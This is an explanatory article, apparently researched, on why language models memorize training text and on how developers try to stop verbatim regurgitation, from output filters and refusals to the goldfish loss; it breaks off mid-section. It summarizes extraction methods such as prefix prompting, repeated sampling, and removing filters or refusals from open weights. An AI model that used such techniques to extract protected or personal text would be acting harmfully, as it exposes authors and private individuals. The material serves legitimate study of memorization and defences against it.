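# Stopping language models from reproducing protected training text without filtering their output

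## How a language model comes to repeat its training text

Large language models write text one small piece at a time, after training on very large collections of text. Those collections include copyrighted books, news articles and personal data, and a model sometimes reproduces parts of them word for word. Developers mostly respond with an output filter, a separate check that blocks or rewrites a passage after the model has generated it. A smaller line of research tries to prevent the copying at its source by changing the model, its training or the distribution it samples from, so that the model does not generate the passage at all, even though the text stays in the training data. Whether this can work depends on how the copying arises.

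### Next-token prediction and the training loss

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy sampling always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text. Many products instead pick at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling).

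Training sets these probabilities. An algorithm runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the training loss. For a text of n tokens the loss is

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Divided by n, this is the model's average surprise. With natural logarithms, a true token at probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, one at 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one at 0.99 adds 0.01.

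A model reduces much of its loss by learning patterns that many texts share, such as grammar or the habits of a genre. But no general rule predicts which of several good adjectives a novelist chose, or the last four digits of a phone number. The loss on those tokens falls only if the parameters shift towards that particular continuation. Later training can undo the small shift from a text that occurs once, but a text that occurs three hundred times shifts the parameters in the same direction each time. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, point out that the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorize what follows every prefix in the training set. Models train on far too much text to come close to this overall, but they can memorize individual passages.

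### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, define memorization as a state of the model in which someone can reconstruct from it, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a particular training text. Regurgitation occurs when the model produces such a copy in its output, whether or not the user intended it. Extraction is regurgitation that a user deliberately causes. A model may therefore have memorized a novel but never regurgitate it, because nobody sends the right prompt or a filter prevents it.

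The definition leaves out mere resemblance. One of Cooper and Grimmelmann's examples is a generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford, which is recognizably Darth Vader and copies no training image. It also leaves out chatbots that fetch a document and paste from it. To a reader the result looks identical, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining regurgitation*, but the text did not come out of the parameters. And the word carries no claim about humanlike memory: Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, treat it as a technical term for training data that leave a strong enough imprint on the parameters for someone to get them out again. (Whether the imprint is itself a copy in law is in dispute.)

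### The probabilistic extraction score

The usual test for memorization gives the model a prefix, the opening of a training text, and checks whether greedy sampling produces the true continuation. This test can miss passages that the model could reproduce under other sampling methods. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an openly available research model. The model's top choice matched the true text for 36 tokens, but the true token ranked second at the next position, so greedy sampling diverged from the text. Under top-k sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage exactly.

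They propose computing that chance directly. For a training passage z, split into a prefix and a continuation,

p_z = p(1st true token | prefix) × p(2nd true token | prefix, 1st) × … × p(last true token | everything before it)

Computing p_z requires no sampling, because a single pass of the model over the real text gives every factor. If the sampler uses the model's probabilities unaltered, p_z equals e^(−L), where L is the training loss summed over the continuation. So any training that lowers the loss on a passage raises the chance that the model will reproduce it verbatim.

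If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the whole passage 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, the figure falls to about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a thousand trillion. A user can raise the chance of seeing the passage by trying repeatedly. If p_z is the probability of producing it in one attempt, the user needs n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z) attempts to have probability p of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance takes four attempts at 0.99 per token and about 580 at 0.9.

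Real scores reach these levels. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that an ordinary left-to-right model scored 0.71 over 32 tokens, or about 0.99 per token, on a passage from a book excerpt that occurred 128 times in training. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues slid a 100-token window along 200 books and scored 14 models, counting a passage as extracted if p_z was at least 0.1%. That threshold corresponds to an average probability of about 87% per token, which models almost never assign to text they have not memorized. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could reproduce nearly all of the book from the first few words, without random sampling.

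A low score is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it covers only one exact string. Cooper and colleagues mention later work in which a single deterministic attempt often produced near-verbatim copies of passages that scored close to the 0.1% threshold.

### What raises memorization

The early work on memorization was about privacy and security, and Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, worries about lawyers who now cite it in copyright cases. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that large models do memorize some of their training text. The prevailing view in 2020 was that they hardly memorize at all, because they pass over huge datasets only a few times and their average loss on training text is barely lower than on new text. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 samples, mostly by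 looking for passages to which GPT-2 assigned a suspiciously high probability compared with another measure. OpenAI then checked the samples against the training data and found that 604 were memorized. These included the contact details of 16 private individuals and usernames from a chat that appeared in only one training document. In a separate test on web links, the largest GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times in its training data, while the smallest reproduced none without extra help.

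In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how memorization varies with model size, repetition and prompt length. They prompted the GPT-Neo models with prefixes from the models' own training data, using a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. The share of sequences continued exactly rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and it rose steadily with the number of repetitions. Longer prefixes also increased it. The 6-billion-parameter model continued 33% of the sequences correctly after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. As a control, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% correctly, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the GPT-Neo model's correct continuations came from memorization rather than good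 guessing.

Prompting a model with a longer prefix reveals more of the training text it has already memorized, so a remedy tested only with short prompts may look more effective than it is.

Natural data cannot fully separate these causes, since a model may repeat a sentence because it is simple or because it was common. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, therefore inserted chosen texts into training data at random, between 0 and 256 times each. Larger models again memorized after fewer copies. Memorization depended on a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion. Timing also had a strong effect. The finished 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten the texts when all the copies fell in the first quarter of training. It memorized more when they all fell in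 the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

The number of copies of a text needed in the training data before a model repeats it varies. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) puts this at about 64 for substantial verbatim recall in a 1-billion-parameter model, and at fewer in larger models.

### Long passages and short facts

Protected material is text a model may learn from but should not reproduce. The two main kinds are long copyrighted passages and short personal facts, such as a phone number or a date of birth. Much of what follows depends on which kind a method is meant to protect.

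The length of a passage alone strongly affects how likely a model is to reproduce it. A change in training that lowers the probability of each correct token from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage from 61% to 0.5%, but a ten-token number still comes out about 35% of the time. Someone trying to extract the number can also keep sampling until it appears, because, as Hayes and colleagues note, phone and credit card numbers can often be checked by means outside the model. For that reason, they decline to set one tolerable level of risk. A rate that is harmless for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data.

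Copyright generally protects how a fact is expressed but not the fact itself, so it doesn't protect a person whose address a model reveals in a new sentence. Wei and colleagues trained models on many differently worded versions of the same templated biographies, so that there was no fixed string to store, but the personal details were still recoverable. For the most heavily repeated biographies, someone who had only the name could recover the details more easily from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on these versions than from the model trained on exact copies. A method that only breaks up verbatim strings could therefore protect novels but do little to protect phone numbers.

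### Where one can intervene

| Place | What the developer does | Prevention at source? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Removes works, or extra copies of them | No, the material itself goes |
| Training loss and procedure | Changes what training rewards, or limits the pull of any one text | Yes |
| Architecture | Steers protected text into parts of the model that can later come out | Yes |
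| Finished weights | Edits the parameters or trains them further | Yes |
| Sampling | Alters the next-token probabilities before the draw | Yes |
| Finished text | Blocks or rewrites the output | No, the model has already proposed it |

Some methods don't fit neatly into one category. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) compares methods that adjust a model's internal activations while it runs. These methods change the probabilities but not the weights, so they belong with the sampling methods. Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, can also teach it to refuse requests. This changes the weights, but it acts on how the model answers a request and may leave the memorized text in them.

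Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorization but doesn't eliminate it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a standard web dataset. Models trained after deduplication emitted memorized text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps for the same or better accuracy. But Carlini, Lee and colleagues still found memorization of text repeated only a few times, and a search for exact duplicates misses near-copies. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), 10% of the sequences that occur 32 times in the Pile, another common dataset, have more than 32 further near-duplicates.

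Removing the works from the training data is more thorough, but the model then loses whatever it would have learned from them. How much that loss matters is not entirely clear. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the sites that had opted out of web crawling, which made up about 8% of the tokens. The average score on ten general benchmarks was 42.8 without those sites and 42.5 with them. Removing them did reduce performance in medicine and on knowledge that comes from tables and lists. Removal was also incomplete, because other sites had republished some of the articles. The proportion of documents that overlapped with *New York Times* pages, at a scale of about 50 words, fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

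Training only on openly licensed text goes further. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports 7-billion-parameter models that match Llama 1 and 2 at similar training budgets, but Llama 1 and 2 are old models. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained identical models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on nine datasets, three of them permissively licensed. At every size, models trained on two of those three, including one derived from the Common Pile, scored lower than models trained on any of the curated mixed-licence datasets. The third, which includes a good deal of synthetic and instruction-style text, produced average scores close to those from a strong mixed-licence dataset, mainly because of two of the eleven tasks.

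Fan and colleagues suggest that training on high-quality copyrighted sources late in the process may help in specialized fields, but Wei and colleagues saw the most memorization at that stage. A developer who wants the benefit of those sources therefore has a reason to include them when the model is most likely to store them word for word.

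## The case for output filters and trained refusals

A developer who wants good books and newspapers in the training data can accept that the model will memorize some of them, and control what the system outputs instead. The argument for this is that a memorized passage does its author little harm until a reader receives it, and a filter acts at that point. A filter also leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model can still report the facts in an article it is blocked from reproducing. When a publisher complains, the operator can add the publisher's articles to the filter the same day, whereas changing the model would require more training and new tests of everything else the model does.

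Training may also be unable to do this job at all. In a brief asking a New York court to decide a suit by book authors without a trial, OpenAI (2026) argues that nothing in the main training run lets a model distinguish an idiom or a public-domain speech from a popular copyrighted passage, because all of them are word sequences that recur. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) makes a similar point for the opposite purpose, quoting an OpenAI presentation that said the training objective made the models "want to regurgitate" their training text. If training rewards copying and carries no information about copyright, something outside training has to identify which text is protected.

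### How often copying reaches users

The same litigation, which also includes suits by The New York Times and other news publishers, has produced the best evidence that copying is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, or about one in 830,000 conversations. The memorandum also reports the results of searches by the plaintiffs' experts.

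| Who counted | Works | Rate, as OpenAI reports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 0.00012% (24 in 20 million) |
| The Times and Daily News | News articles | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | News articles | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | News articles | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | News articles | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI's expert | 212 books | 0.00007% (14 in 20 million) |
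| The authors' side | Books | 0.00003% (31 in 108 million) |

The copied passages were short. The longest from the news articles were 29 and 43 words long, and only two of the 14 book passages exceeded 32 words.

The plaintiffs' rates come from their opponent's brief, and they can't all be percentages of the same total. 0.000002% of 20 million conversations is less than half a conversation, so The Intercept's expert must have searched a larger set or counted individual replies instead of conversations.

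Both sides also tried to provoke copying. OpenAI's expert asked questions about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copies in more than 68,000 replies. When he used prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles, he recovered 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for three of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts, some on models and settings unavailable to ChatGPT users, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles. The authors' expert used 5.3 million prompts and got one unbroken run of 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones*, which is several pages, or 0.62% of the book.

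The publishers dispute the sample. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the first suit, replaced more than 1.7 million of those the publishers had selected, and redacted names and web domains they needed for their searches. They also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages, but this matters less here because fetched text is not memorized. The alleged destruction of nearly all logs from the API, the interface through which other companies build on OpenAI's models, would be a more serious gap. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that, as of mid-November 2026, the judge had not yet decided the main question of whether the training was lawful.

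Even with a perfect sample, the count would cover only the plaintiffs' works and only verbatim or near-verbatim copies. In most of the sampled conversations nobody wanted an old article, so the rate is weak evidence of what happens when somebody does. A tiny rate can also still produce many copies. The publishers' motion refers to tens of billions of stored conversations, and at OpenAI's own rate every ten billion would contain about 12,000 copies.

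The count also can't show that the filter is the reason copying was rare. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million conversations from before it had a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together with the original 20 million they make 108 million, the number the authors' side searched for books. If those are the same conversations, copying of books was no more common without the filter than with it. The two sides may have searched differently, so this is only suggestive. It supports the claim that ordinary users rarely trigger copying, but leaves open how much the filter reduces it.

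### Blocking copied text word by word

The simplest filter searches the finished reply for protected text and discards the reply if it finds a match. The program can then generate another. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter of this kind, which blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. The method fails when the model assigns a very high probability to a memorized passage, because every new attempt produces the same text and the user gets nothing.

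*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a finer check, MemFree, which works on n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. Each time the model proposes a token, MemFree joins it to the previous n − 1 tokens and looks up the result in a list of n-grams from the training data. If the n-gram is on the list, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the sampler picks another, so the model can still finish its reply. MemFree is a borderline case because it changes the probabilities before the draw, as prevention at source does, but depends on an outside list and so has the strengths and weaknesses of a filter.

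The training data are too large to search quickly at every token, so MemFree stores the n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact table used to check whether an item has probably been stored before. A very small one might have ten bits, all set to 0, and two hash functions. A hash function turns any phrase into a number, here from 1 to 10, that looks random but is always the same for that phrase.

- To store "the lamps went out early", the program computes its two numbers, say 2 and 7, and sets those bits to 1.
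- "She kept his letters anyway" gives 4 and 9, so the program sets those bits too.
- The model is now about to write "we had soup for lunch", which is in neither text. Its numbers happen to be 2 and 9. Both bits are already 1, so the filter reports a match and MemFree blocks the word "lunch".

This is a false positive. With four of the ten bits set, a new phrase has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of causing one. False negatives are impossible because the bits for a stored phrase are always set. Real filters are much larger. With ten bits per stored phrase and seven hash functions, the false-positive rate is about 0.8%.

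A false positive does little harm in MemFree, since the model just writes a different word, such as "dinner" instead of "lunch". At the same false-positive rate, a check that rejected a finished reply after a single match would wrongly reject about 80% of harmless replies if each required 200 lookups.

An output filter can block any sequence of n tokens that appears in the training data. If n is small, the filter blocks common phrases that nobody owns, and if n is large, recognizable pieces get through. Ippolito and colleagues used ten tokens for the Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset. A filter of all its 10-grams took 40.5 gigabytes. Keeping only those that occur more than once reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes, and they found no loss in the model's performance on other tasks.

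### From blocking to rewriting

In 2024, Boyi Wei, Weijia Shi and colleagues compared competing methods in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, using a benchmark they named CoTaEval. They started from the premise that a good method must stop the model from reciting a work while preserving the facts in it. They tested instructions to the model, filters that act during generation, and unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. No method did well on every measure. Unlearning in particular made models considerably less useful, and supporters of filters have cited this result since. The result covers only the methods of 2024, so later ones need their own tests.

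In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended CoTaEval's set-up to test BloomScrub, a system that rewrites copied text in a finished reply instead of blocking it.

1. A program slides a window of 25 characters along the reply and looks up each position in a Bloom filter of the protected works, ignoring case, spacing and punctuation.
2. It joins consecutive matches into one quotation. A quotation of 50 characters, about nine words, takes 26 matches in a row, so isolated false positives do no damage.
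3. If any quotation reaches the chosen length, a second model receives the reply with a list of the offending quotations and an instruction to rewrite it without them.
4. The program checks the new version and repeats the process up to a set limit. If a long quotation remains, the operator can have the system decline to answer.

To make the test hard, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further on the articles themselves. They then gave it the opening 200 tokens of each article and let it continue. These are the results for 28,000 *New York Times* articles:

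| Method | Replies with a quotation over 50 characters | Over 100 characters | Score on factual questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 62.5% | 20.0% | 47.9 |
| Instruction not to copy | 63.7% | 20.0% | 44.2 |
| MemFree | 33.4% | 0.7% | 45.0 |
| R-CAD | 55.0% | 13.2% | 47.9 |
| BloomScrub | 10.9% | 0.0% | 47.8 |

R-CAD shifts the next-token probabilities away from the protected article, so it needs access to that article. Telling the model not to copy had no effect. MemFree removed nearly all the long quotations but left many short ones, because it intervenes only at the last token of an n-gram and leaves the earlier tokens in place. It also lowered the score on the factual questions by almost three points, while BloomScrub barely lowered it. A rewriting model can keep a long official name that has no substitute, which MemFree would break up.

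If the operator lets BloomScrub decline to answer, it can guarantee that its output contains no quotation above the threshold. The guarantee covers only word-for-word quotation from works in the filter, so it does not rule out a close paraphrase, which the rewriting step may well produce.

### Trained refusals

To train refusals, the developer collects requests for protected text, such as the first chapter of a recent novel, and pairs each with the desired reply, perhaps a refusal and an offer to summarize. Further training on these pairs makes such replies more likely. The examples also have to include requests that should be granted, such as one for a public-domain poem, or the model will learn to refuse too much.

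OpenAI describes refusals as the third of four layers of protection against reproducing training text. The first two are removing duplicates from the training data and using training settings that discourage memorization, such as not reusing any excerpt until the model has been through the whole set. The fourth is a Bloom filter on the output, which serves as a "fail-safe". OpenAI calls the refusal training "enormously successful" based on its internal evaluations.

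The main advantage of a trained refusal over a filter is that it doesn't need a list of protected works. The model can recognize and refuse a request for a song lyric that the developer never indexed. But if a user asks for an essay in a certain style and the model reproduces a memorized paragraph, the request gave it no reason to refuse. Even when the model does refuse a request, other prompts may still elicit the memorized text.

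### Detectors that read the model's internal activity

Some detectors examine not the model's output but its activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. They fall between filtering and prevention at source. A developer can record activations while the model recites memorized passages and while it writes ordinary text, then train a small classifier to distinguish the two. Researchers call these detectors white-box because they need access to the model's internals. *ISACL* (2025) applies the idea before the model writes anything. Its classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate the risk that copyrighted text will follow, so the system can stop or change the reply.

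Such a classifier does not compare strings, so if reciting from memory has a recognizable internal signature, it could catch a memorized passage that is on nobody's list or that comes out slightly altered. But unlike a Bloom filter, which is guaranteed not to miss a stored phrase, the classifier can miss memorized text, and it can also flag text that was not memorized. Its accuracy on kinds of text absent from its training examples has to be measured. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can recite as before once someone turns the classifier off.

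### What filters miss

The best-known objection comes from Ippolito and colleagues, who built MemFree to show that even a perfect filter for exact copies gives a false sense of privacy. Copilot's filter stopped a famous piece of code in its original form but let it through with superficial changes. Models running under MemFree produced near-copies without being prompted to, with a changed punctuation mark or "&" in place of "and". Counting close matches as well as exact ones raised the number of memorized passages in one standard test by up to a factor of two. The researchers warn that their measure of closeness is rough and that a filter built on it might block a good deal of legitimate text. BloomScrub ignores case and punctuation, so it catches the simplest of these changes, but it doesn't catch synonyms or translation.

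A filter also needs a list of everything it should protect. OpenAI considers it infeasible to check every output against its full training data, so it ran tests to find the sequences most prone to regurgitation and put those in its filter, which therefore misses any sequence the tests missed. MemFree's option of storing only repeated text can also miss memorized text, since GPT-2 memorized usernames from a chat that appeared in a single document. Storing everything is possible in principle. At the ratio Ippolito and colleagues report, a dataset a hundred times the size of the Pile would need a filter of about four terabytes.

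This scheme works poorly for personal data. A phone number is shorter than BloomScrub's 25-character window, so the system would never detect it. Shortening the window enough to catch it would flag a large share of ordinary prose. A filter made only of phone numbers would create a new risk, because anyone who obtained a copy could test every possible number to find which ones match.

A filter runs on the operator's computers, so when a developer publishes a model's weights for download, whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. Refusal training is built into the weights, but anyone who downloads them can train the model further, which can remove the refusals. Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, is available for download.

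### The reply from layered defences

Defenders of filters can accept most of this and answer that no single layer has to be perfect. Suppose that removing duplicates cuts memorized output to a tenth, that refusals stop 90% of what remains, and that a filter catches 99% of the rest. Only one copy in 10,000 then gets through, though each layer alone would be inadequate. Some evidence suggests that the layers in real products do combine their effects. Rijo describes a January 2026 experiment in which Stanford researchers tried to extract the first Harry Potter book from commercial systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of it without any attempt to defeat its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped near 4% after 5,179 attempts. Part of the difference may be due to how much each model had memorized.

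The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and against a determined user they probably don't. A request unusual enough that the model doesn't recognize it as a demand for a book is also likely to produce the text in an unusual form, which an exact-match filter misses. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for accidental copying, which is what the conversation logs mostly measure. Layering is therefore a good answer for a company that runs its own model and worries about ordinary customers, but a developer who releases the weights keeps only the safeguards built into them.

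## The case for changing the training loss so that text is not stored

Filters and refusals act on text that a model can already produce. The alternative is to change training so that the model never fully memorizes any long passage. It then cannot reproduce one in full, even when its weights are public and no filter is running.

Changing the loss also avoids OpenAI's objection that training carries no information about which text is protected, because a loss that prevents long word-for-word recall of any text doesn't need that information. Grammar, facts and style recur across many texts in different words, so a model can in principle learn them without storing any one text exactly.

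### Leaving gaps in what the model learns

The best-known method of this kind is the goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* The model reads the whole training text as usual and assigns a probability to every next token, but the training algorithm ignores the result for about one token in k. For a text of n tokens the loss is

L = −(1/|G|) × [G₁ log p(x₁) + G₂ log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + Gₙ log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

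where Gᵢ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. An ignored token still serves as context for the tokens after it, so the model always sees intact prose. But training never raises the probability of that token at that point in the passage.

When the model later continues the passage, it reaches a word that was left out of the training loss and has to predict it from general knowledge of language alone. If it picks a different word, that changes the context for everything after it, and the continuation usually diverges from the original.

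Suppose k = 4 and the model assigns probability 1 to every token it trained on and 0.5 to the true token at each gap. A 100-token passage has about 25 gaps, so the chance of reproducing all of it is 0.5²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million. The same model trained with the ordinary loss would reproduce it every time.

This works only if every copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the program chose them at random each time, a token would be left out of training only if a gap fell on it in every copy. The probability of that is (1/4)^r for r copies, or about 1 in 1,000 for five, so a 100-token passage would probably have no gaps left. Skipping every fourth token, counted from the start of the training sequence, can also put the gaps in different places, because copies of a news article start at different points in different sequences.

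Hans and colleagues therefore use the text to determine the gaps. At each position, the program hashes the preceding h tokens to a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the next token out of the loss if that number is below 1/k. Two copies of an article then have the same gaps, even if the websites put different headers and advertisements around them.

Choosing h involves a compromise. If h is too small, the model never learns the ends of some common phrases. With h = 7, for instance, it might never learn the last word of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power". Hans and colleagues used h = 13, because a run of 13 tokens rarely recurs unless someone has copied it.

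In the paper's own comparison, random gaps protected only slightly less well than hashed ones at the same k, a smaller difference than this reasoning predicts. The argument for hashing is sound, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

### Tests on models of up to 405 billion parameters

Hans and colleagues first tried to force memorization by training Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4.

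They also trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, which included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. At k = 3 and k = 4, the models' continuations were mostly no closer to the true text than those of a model never trained on the passages. At k = 4, the first wrong token fell on a gap in 81% of the passages, as expected if the gaps cause the model to fail to reproduce them.

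The models still learned from the articles. Adding Wikipedia to the training data raised the goldfish models' scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, as much as it raised the ordinary model's. But because the loss ignores some tokens, a goldfish model at k = 4 had to read 26.7 billion tokens to learn as much as an ordinary model did from 20 billion.

Large models are a harder test because they memorize after fewer repetitions. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles. The models saw one group of 200 articles once, another four times and a third six times. The researchers left a fourth group out of this training as a control. They counted an article as memorized if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly.

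After six passes, models of up to 13 billion parameters had memorized less than 1% of the articles on average, while Llama 2 70B had memorized 47% and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 67%. The 70B models memorized about 5% after a single pass, so removing duplicates would not have protected those articles. With the goldfish loss, memorization fell to about the level of the control group.

Singh and colleagues used k = 2, which leaves half of all tokens out of the loss. That includes about 25 of the last 50 tokens of an article, and an article counted as not memorized if even one word differed. The experiment shows that the method stops exact copying at this scale, but it doesn't measure near-copies or how much ability the model lost.

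*Positional Fragility in LLMs* used a far lighter setting that ignored only 2% of tokens (k = 50), selected by a hash of the preceding 50 tokens. The experimenters trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of this text came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books that stood in for copyrighted ones, and chosen excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times. The models then received the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and wrote the next 500.

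The measure was Rouge-L, which takes the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the true text. Unrelated book passages score about 0.18. After 128 repetitions, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. Scores still tended to rise with model size and repetitions.

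The light setting had little effect on general ability. Each cell in this table gives the score with the ordinary loss, then with the goldfish loss. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 18.71 / 18.96 | 15.42 / 15.01 | 13.15 / 12.44 |
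| HellaSwag (finishing descriptions) | 40.4 / 40.4 | 46.1 / 46.0 | 49.7 / 50.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 68.1 / 67.7 | 73.7 / 71.8 | 76.0 / 76.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder questions) | 33.4 / 32.1 | 38.4 / 36.5 | 42.2 / 43.0 |

The smaller models lost up to two points on the science questions, and the largest gained about one. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% of the tokens would make a model better, so much of this is probably chance variation between training runs.

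### Apertus

The largest known use of the goldfish loss is in Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose weights, training data and code are all public. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the models on 15 trillion tokens with the same light setting, which excluded about 0.3 trillion tokens from the loss. They had already removed websites that opted out of AI crawling, so the goldfish loss was a second safeguard for the remaining text.

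The developers also planted Gutenberg excerpts, up to 128 times each. With greedy sampling, the 70-billion-parameter model's average Rouge-L score was 0.188 for the most repeated excerpts and 0.178 for excerpts it had never seen. Greedy sampling also made the model repeat itself, which can lower the score without protecting the text. The developers therefore tested random sampling too, which produced more varied text and equally low scores.

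It is unclear how much of this the goldfish loss achieved. At k = 50, a model that had stored everything except the gaps would reproduce the text correctly for about 50 tokens before its first likely error. But for the most repeated excerpts, the longest unbroken match averaged only six or seven tokens, compared with five for unseen text, so the model had evidently not stored much of the text between the gaps either.

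One likely reason is that the copies were spread over trillions of tokens instead of 83 billion. Wei and colleagues found that models memorize less from the same number of copies when the corpus is larger. There is no 70-billion-parameter Apertus trained with the ordinary loss for comparison, so the smaller Gutenberg experiments are better evidence for the effect of the changed loss.

### Weighting tokens and moving text

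The goldfish loss chooses which tokens to leave out without considering what they are. In *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, Li, Larson and Leach (2026) keep every token but weight it using TF-IDF, a standard text-search formula that scores a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in others. In an article on physics, "gravity" counts for more and "the" for less, which weakens the training pressure to reproduce the exact wording.

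In five models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, the method shortened the longest memorized run by 14% on average. These runs were only two to five tokens long to begin with, because the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. When they trained all the parameters of the smallest model, the average run fell by 58%, from 8.3 tokens to 3.5. The method adds less than 3% more computation. It looks less suited to personal data, because the formula gives a high weight to a name that recurs in one file and appears nowhere else.

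*Positional Fragility in LLMs* also tested moving the text later in the training sequence without changing the loss. Models recall a passage most easily when it appeared at the start of the sequence, so the experiment placed 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before each excerpt. After 128 repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model's Rouge-L score was 0.181, compared with 0.965 when the excerpts came first. But its perplexity on the true continuation was 3.6, compared with 82 for excerpts that occurred once, so it had learned a good deal about the wording that greedy sampling did not reveal.

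### Penalizing what only one record can explain

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the tokens to hold back by comparing two models. The method is for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of specialized records, such as patient files or job applications.

1. The developer splits the records at random into two halves.
2. A reference model trains on one half with the ordinary loss and then stays fixed.
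3. The target model, which the developer intends to release, trains on the other half. It incurs a penalty wherever it gives the true token a much higher probability than the reference does.

For each token the target's loss is

−log p(x) + w × max(0, log p(x) − log p_ref(x) − ε)

where p is the target's probability, p_ref is the reference's, w sets the strength of the penalty and ε is the advantage the target may have before the penalty applies.

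Suppose an application gives the address "14 Larch Street". Both halves of the training data contain many addresses, so both models learn that "Street" is a likely ending, and the difference between them on that token is close to zero. But only the target was trained on this application, so only it can learn to give "14" a high probability, and the penalty applies to that token. Nobody has to mark in advance which details are private.

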